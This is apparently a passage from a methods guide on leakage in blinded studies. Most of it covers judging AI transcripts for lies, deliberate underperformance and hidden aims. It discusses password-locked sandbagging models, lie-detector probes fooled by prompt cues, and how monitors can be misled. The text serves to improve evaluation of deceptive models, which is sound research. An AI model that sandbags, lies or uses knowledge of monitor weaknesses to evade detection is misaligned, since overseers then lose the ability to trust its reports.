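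Anyone who filters items should hold back at least one cue-only judge of a different kind for a final test. If that judge also does no better than chance, the filter has probably removed more cues than just those detected by the model used to build it. The remaining items may still be harder than the full set or cover different topics, so a score on them may not apply to the full set. The researcher should report which topics lost the most items.

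### Correcting the score

When new judging is impossible, a researcher may be able to estimate how the judge did on the items that didn't leak. Let *a* be the overall accuracy, *s* the share of items that leaked and *c* the judge's accuracy on those items. If *x* is the accuracy on the rest, then

*a* = *sc* + (1 − *s*)*x*,

and so

*x* = (*a* − *sc*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

With *a* = 0.80, *s* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.95, the result is (0.80 − 0.285) ÷ 0.70 = 0.74. In a study of 200 items, the judge got 160 right, including 57 of the 60 that leaked, which leaves 103 correct out of the 140 that did not leak. The 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 81%, so in a task with two choices the judge still did clearly better than chance on those 140 items.

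A researcher who knows exactly which items leaked can just count, as in the example, without using the formula. The formula is most useful for a published study that gives only the overall score, or when an audit of a sample has produced estimates of *s* and *c*. The result depends heavily on those estimates. For an overall accuracy of 0.80, it varies as follows.

| Share that leaked | *c* = 0.85 | *c* = 0.95 | *c* = 1.00 |
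|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Publishing a table like this is more honest than choosing one pair of values. The correction can also go wrong in ways that no range of values will reveal:

- The researcher uses the cue-only judge's accuracy for *c*. The real judge had the content as well as the cues and may have done better, or may have ignored the cues and done worse.
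- Some leaks remain undetected, so the "clean" items aren't clean and *x* is too high.
- The leak helped with other items too, as it does in a closed set or when a judge learns something from one transcript and uses it on the next.
- The items that leaked were unusually easy or hard. The formula gives the accuracy on the other items, and this may differ from what the judge would have scored on the full set without the leak.
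- The task has no correct answer. If judges are choosing the answer they prefer, there is no accuracy to put into the formula.

If the formula gives an impossible result, at least one input is wrong. For example, if overall accuracy were 0.25, with the same 30% of items leaked and 95% accuracy on them, the formula would give a negative number, because the leaked items alone should have contributed 0.285 to overall accuracy. The inputs can still be wrong when the result is plausible.

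The correction gives only a rough idea of whether the original conclusion could still hold. If accuracy stays well above chance under every reasonable combination, the leak probably doesn't fully explain it. If some combinations bring it down to chance, the study needs to be judged again before anyone relies on it.

### What to disclose

Other people can repeat these checks only if they have the material that the judges received, which Marks had to piece together from letters and borrowed transcripts. A report of a blinded study should include or make available:

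- an exact copy of each judge's package, with the file names and the order in which the items arrived
- the key, the code and seed that produced it, and a record of who had access to it and when
- the original texts, the edited texts and the log of changes
- every verdict, including ties, refusals and items that the researchers later dropped, with the reason for dropping them
- how the researchers chose the judges, and how many they tried and rejected
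- for an LLM judge, the exact model version, prompt and settings, and its complete replies
- what the cue-only judges received, how many items they guessed, how many they got right and what score guessing would give
- the wording and timing of any questionnaire about the source, with the correct, incorrect and "don't know" answers counted separately for each source
- the score before any repair as well as after it

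Records like these make it possible to add a judge later. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* could test five further models with the same items, prompt, option order and settings as before, and it kept every reply. All five models were released before the question bank, which reduces the risk that they had learned the questions from the published version.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything at once. Transcripts may contain private information, models may train on a benchmark once it is public, and further blind judging may still be under way, as Puthoff said of the SRI transcripts. They can still deposit a complete copy with an independent archive before the judging starts, set a release date and let an outside auditor inspect the copy in the meantime. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string of characters that would almost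 certainly change if anyone altered a single letter. When the archive releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they are the ones the researchers deposited.

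## Judging model transcripts for lying, deliberate underperformance or hidden aims

Testing whether a judge can spot a lying AI model requires some transcripts in which the model lied and others in which it didn't. Models seldom lie in response to ordinary questions, so researchers usually cause the lies, for example by instructing the model to deceive. That instruction then stays in the transcript and often reveals whether the model lied.

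The same problem affects studies of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and of hidden aims trained into a model. An editor can delete instructions from a transcript before a person or an LLM judges it. This doesn't work when the judge is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal computations, because the computations at the model's answer depend on all the text before it. Sometimes the judge needs the instructions to know what is true, as when a fictional company's prompt contains the facts that the model lies about.

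### How a keyword can pass for a lie detector

Suppose a study has 1,000 lying and 1,000 honest transcripts.

| | Lying | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an instruction to deceive | 900 | 50 |
| Contains no such instruction | 100 | 950 |

A program that searches for the instruction and ignores the model's answers will catch 90% of the lying transcripts and clear 95% of the honest ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 92.5%. In general, if the cue appears in a share *a* of the lying transcripts and *b* of the honest ones, the rule scores

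½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Making *a* and *b* equal fixes this, and researchers call it crossing the cue with the label. With 500 transcripts for each of the four combinations of cue and label, the keyword rule gets two combinations entirely right and two entirely wrong, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while a judge who detects lies does well on all four.

Simple text-matching rules can score well on real benchmarks. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tested a scan that reads the first 1,500 characters of a court document and returns the longest answer option whose name appears there. On one Dutch task it scored 96%, compared with 50% for always giving the most common answer. On a Polish task it scored 66%, and seven language models scored only 1 to 7 points higher. The models also did well on another Dutch task where the scan found nothing, so a high score alone doesn't prove a leak.

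Any one keyword is less useful to a judge in a large and varied dataset, but each part can contain a different cue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with lies elicited by games, instructions, pressure and personas. For the personas, the researchers generated a long transcript in which the assistant behaved disreputably, then let the model write the last turn, which was often a lie. A judge could predict many of those lies from the earlier behaviour unless honest last turns also follow equally disreputable behaviour.

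### Filling the missing cells

Crossing is harder to carry out than to plan, because a model told to lie seldom tells the truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, got around this by moving answers between prompts. They asked three models each factual question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The assistant gave the true answers and the characters gave the false ones, so the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) predicted the label perfectly. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt and ran the detectors again.

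The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Here, AUC is the probability that a probe rates a random true answer as more honest than a random false one.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
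| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Plain statements, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes had learned from examples in which the prompt revealed the label, and they did worst under the shared prompt. Training on those examples may have caused their poor results, but another probe trained on opposing instructions had a score that fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

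A probe that relied only on the prompt cue would fall to 0.5 without it. This one scored 0.328, so something else must have led it to usually rate false answers as more honest than true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that it was responding to obedience, because a true answer disobeys a flat-earther's prompt. In the bracket test, they asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All four earlier probes in the table usually rated the wrong answer, which followed the bracket instruction, as more honest.

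Obedience doesn't explain all the results either. The third and fourth probes did as badly as the others on the bracket test but scored well under the shared prompt. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other cues probably remain. Their own probe, in the last row, was trained on examples designed to help it pass the bracket test, so its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence for it than its bracket test result.

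A full crossing would use both prompts with both kinds of answer.

| System prompt | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Obeys | Disobeys |
| Flat-earther | Disobeys | Obeys |

With equal numbers in each cell, neither the prompt nor whether the model obeys it predicts the label alone. A judge can still combine the two, for example by inferring that a flat-earther who stays in character is saying something false, but it has to pay attention to the answer to do so.

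The drawback is that the model didn't choose to write the answers that researchers supplied. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, point out that its internal state may differ when it reproduces existing text instead of choosing to lie. Researchers can avoid this by asking the model many times and keeping the rare answers that fit an empty cell, although these may be odd in other ways.

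### When two labels are identical

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that an uncrossed design can be badly misleading. In his game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On the ally trials, the truth and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those trials may have learned either one, and there is no way to tell which from the training data. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

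He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted to the ally trials then scored an AUC of 0.006 on the rival trials. The required answer on rival trials is the reverse of the truth, so the same probe scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the truth, so the information was still there, although the 0.006 could be misread as a sign that the model had hidden or lost it.

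The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Even with these two caveats, a low score isn't enough to infer hidden knowledge.

Jayabahu also found two models that gave rivals false answers 46.5% and 53.5% of the time. Splitting the false answers by the true value showed that each model gave rivals the same answer whatever the value was, and so was wrong about half the time. Without that split, the rates look like occasional lying.

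### Whether the key is right

Crossing assumes that the labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they often aren't, because labeling a response "deceptive" means making a claim about what the model believed and intended. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility that has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene that described the agent's posture and gaze. The benchmark would label this dishonest, though it may be closer to fiction.

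A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise, so calling itself Qwen may have been a sincere mistake. They recommend varying the situation to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. For example, a dog might whine to go out when it only wants to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door and isn't trying to mislead its owner.

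They also asked Gemini who was likely to have written various prompts from the benchmark. It often answered "an AI safety researcher", which it rarely did for prompts from real users. If a study takes its dishonest transcripts from staged tests and its honest ones from ordinary use, a judge could sort them by how staged they seem.

Spontaneous lies can't be labelled by an instruction to lie, so a rater has to judge the responses first. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used ratings from 0 to 3 for one version of its dataset and from 0 to 100 for another. If the rater sees a suspicious prompt and marks the response accordingly, information from the prompt can leak into the answer key.

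Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes detected instructed lies almost perfectly but did little or no better than chance on spontaneous ones. The sample of spontaneous lies was small, and some of the labels are debatable. In one pair, a logistics system answers a priest who asks whether his donation shipments are safe. The response labelled truthful and the one labelled deceptive both reveal that shipments containing explosives got through undetected, and neither mentions that terrorists later used them. The probe gave both a 9% chance of being a lie. Its score for the response labelled deceptive counts as a miss, although the two responses barely differ in honesty.

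Researchers can get more reliable labels by training a model to have a secret and checking that it knows the secret. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models and looked for the secret in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An LLM judge that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the three other detectors. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison partly favours the judge, because they kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

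It is better to take the label from evidence the judge doesn't see. One of the 13 models secretly assumed its user was a woman and, when asked, denied knowing the user's sex. But its French translation of "I went to the bakery" used the feminine form of the verb. A researcher can use the translation to establish the belief and show the judge only the denial.

The questions can also reveal which answers are lies. Cooney and colleagues asked this model about the user's sex, where it lied, and about topics such as age or hair colour, where they expected honesty. A judge who worked out that the model always lied on one topic could ignore the answers. An unaltered model honestly doesn't know the user's sex, so putting the same questions to it would add honest answers on that topic.

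### A blinded hunt for sandbagging models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most carefully blinded studies in this field, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partner organisations. A red team prepared five models: two that deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign ones. A blue team had to tell them apart without knowing how the red team had trained them.

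Several rules protected the blind:

- A trial game with simpler models tested the handover for gaps before the real one.
- Blue team members had to disclose any exposure to information about the key.
- They were not allowed to work out which public model each one came from, or to use comparisons between the five models as evidence.
- The red team gave some models harmless quirks. Baobab, a benign model, and Oak, a sandbagging one, both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions.

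Without the quirks trained into benign models, the blue team might have found the sandbaggers just by noticing which models had been through extra training. An earlier blinded audit by Samuel Marks and other AI researchers did not include benign models designed to cause false alarms.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, and two after the rules changed to allow it to train the models. Coin tosses would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the first result is poor but doesn't show that the team was worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues also think the team exaggerated its confidence, because winning required at least 90% confidence for every sandbagger.

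In its most telling mistake, the blue team gave a 95% probability that Yew, a benign model, was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the small model that the team had as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they read ordinary failures as suspicious. The same behaviour had seemed innocent in the reference model because they knew that model was benign.

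The original model remained a cue, because both sandbaggers came from Llama 3.3 70B and none of the benign models did. This evidently didn't help the blue team, who were not told which original model the sandbaggers came from. But a detector trained on these five models could learn to recognise Llama 3.3 70B instead of sandbagging. Making a benign and a sandbagging version of each original model would prevent that.

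After the game, both teams tried more techniques with access to the answer key. Several looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues rightly don't count this as strong evidence that a blinded team would have succeeded, because people who know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it produces that answer.

A study also needs benign models to show that judges can detect a hidden aim. All 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026) have hidden behaviours, so an auditor who always answers "yes" is always right. The collection can still test whether auditors identify which behaviour a model has. *AuditBench* also found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. A comparison of two hidden aims therefore needs the same training method for both, or the method could explain the difference.

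### Leaks from the way the study runs

Other leaks come from practical decisions that have nothing to do with deception.

| Leak | How it reveals the label | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions run in separate batches | Dates, software versions or output limits differ | Run both conditions together in random order, with the same settings |
| Run identifiers | The model prints a file path such as "sandbag_run_3" | Choose random names before the run |
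| Different prompts for altered and unaltered models | The judge can sort by prompt | Give every prompt to both kinds of model |
| Extra training for altered models only | Training leaves quirks of style | Train the comparison models too, on harmless material |
| One judge sees many transcripts from one altered model | The judge recognises the model and repeats the verdict | Spread its transcripts across judges, or use a fresh context for each |

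A model that sees "sandbag" in a path may infer that it is in a test and behave differently. Editing the transcript afterwards cannot undo that, so names matter before the run.

Repeated transcripts from one model also make a study look larger than it is. If each of *n* transcripts comes from a model that supplies *m* of them, and *r* is the correlation between the judge's success on two transcripts from the same model, the study is worth roughly

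*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

independent transcripts. With 20 models, 50 transcripts from each and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 transcripts are worth about 93. If the judge is always right or always wrong about a given model, they are worth 20. Spreading the transcripts across judges doesn't remove this limit, because a quirk can mislead every judge.

A trained detector should be tested on models and prompts that are absent from its training set. Cooney and colleagues did this with prompts in another part of their study, tuning the detectors on 20 and testing them on 128 others. This stops a detector from scoring well by memorising particular wordings. The detector may still learn to tell prompts that encourage lying from prompts that encourage honesty, so crossing is still needed.

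An auditor who has to judge a whole model, as the blue team did, needs to see many of its transcripts. Each model then counts as only one data point. With five models, only a perfect score would be significant at the 5% level, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right 3% of the time. If the auditors knew that exactly two models were sandbagging, a random guess would get all five right one time in ten, so researchers shouldn't reveal the number.

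### When context is evidence

A reasonable objection is that a monitor in real use will see the context and should use it. If a company instructs its chatbot to hide a fee from customers, a monitor that ignores the instruction misses useful information. Varying the instruction independently of the label would then make the test less realistic.

The objection is right about monitors used to pick out conversations for a closer look. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful as one tool among several even if they respond only to something correlated with lying, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. Context can be enough for the weak hope but not for the strong one, because an instruction to lie doesn't show whether the model obeyed.

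Even the weak hope requires the cue to be about as common in real use as in the study. In the example with 2,000 transcripts, 95% of the transcripts flagged by the keyword rule contain lies. Suppose that only 1% of real conversations contain a lie, and the rule flags lies and honest conversations at the same rates as before. In 10,000 conversations it flags 90 lies and 495 honest conversations, so 15% of its flags are correct. If only a tenth of real lies follow an instruction, it finds 10 of the 100 lies, and 2% of its flags are correct. The rule's 92.5% accuracy in the example resulted from how the researchers chose to produce the lies.

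A cue counts as evidence of lying if it will be available to the monitor in deployment and its link with lying doesn't come from how the researchers built the dataset. The same words can be evidence in one case and leakage in another.

| Cue | Evidence | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to deceive | A real operator wrote it | The researchers added it to produce the lying half |
| Plan to lie in the chain of thought | The label comes from another source | The label comes from the same passage |
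| Claim that contradicts a log of the model's actions | The log records what happened in both conditions | Only the lying condition includes a log |
| Unusual style | A check on new models links it to lying | It is a side effect of how one model was trained |

Researchers can answer the objection by reporting one score for a realistic mix of conversations and separate scores for each context, where the lying and honest transcripts have the same instruction. A monitor that scores 90% on the mix and 55% within each context mainly detects instructions. It may still be worth running, but if it doesn't flag a conversation without an instruction, that is almost no evidence that the model was honest.
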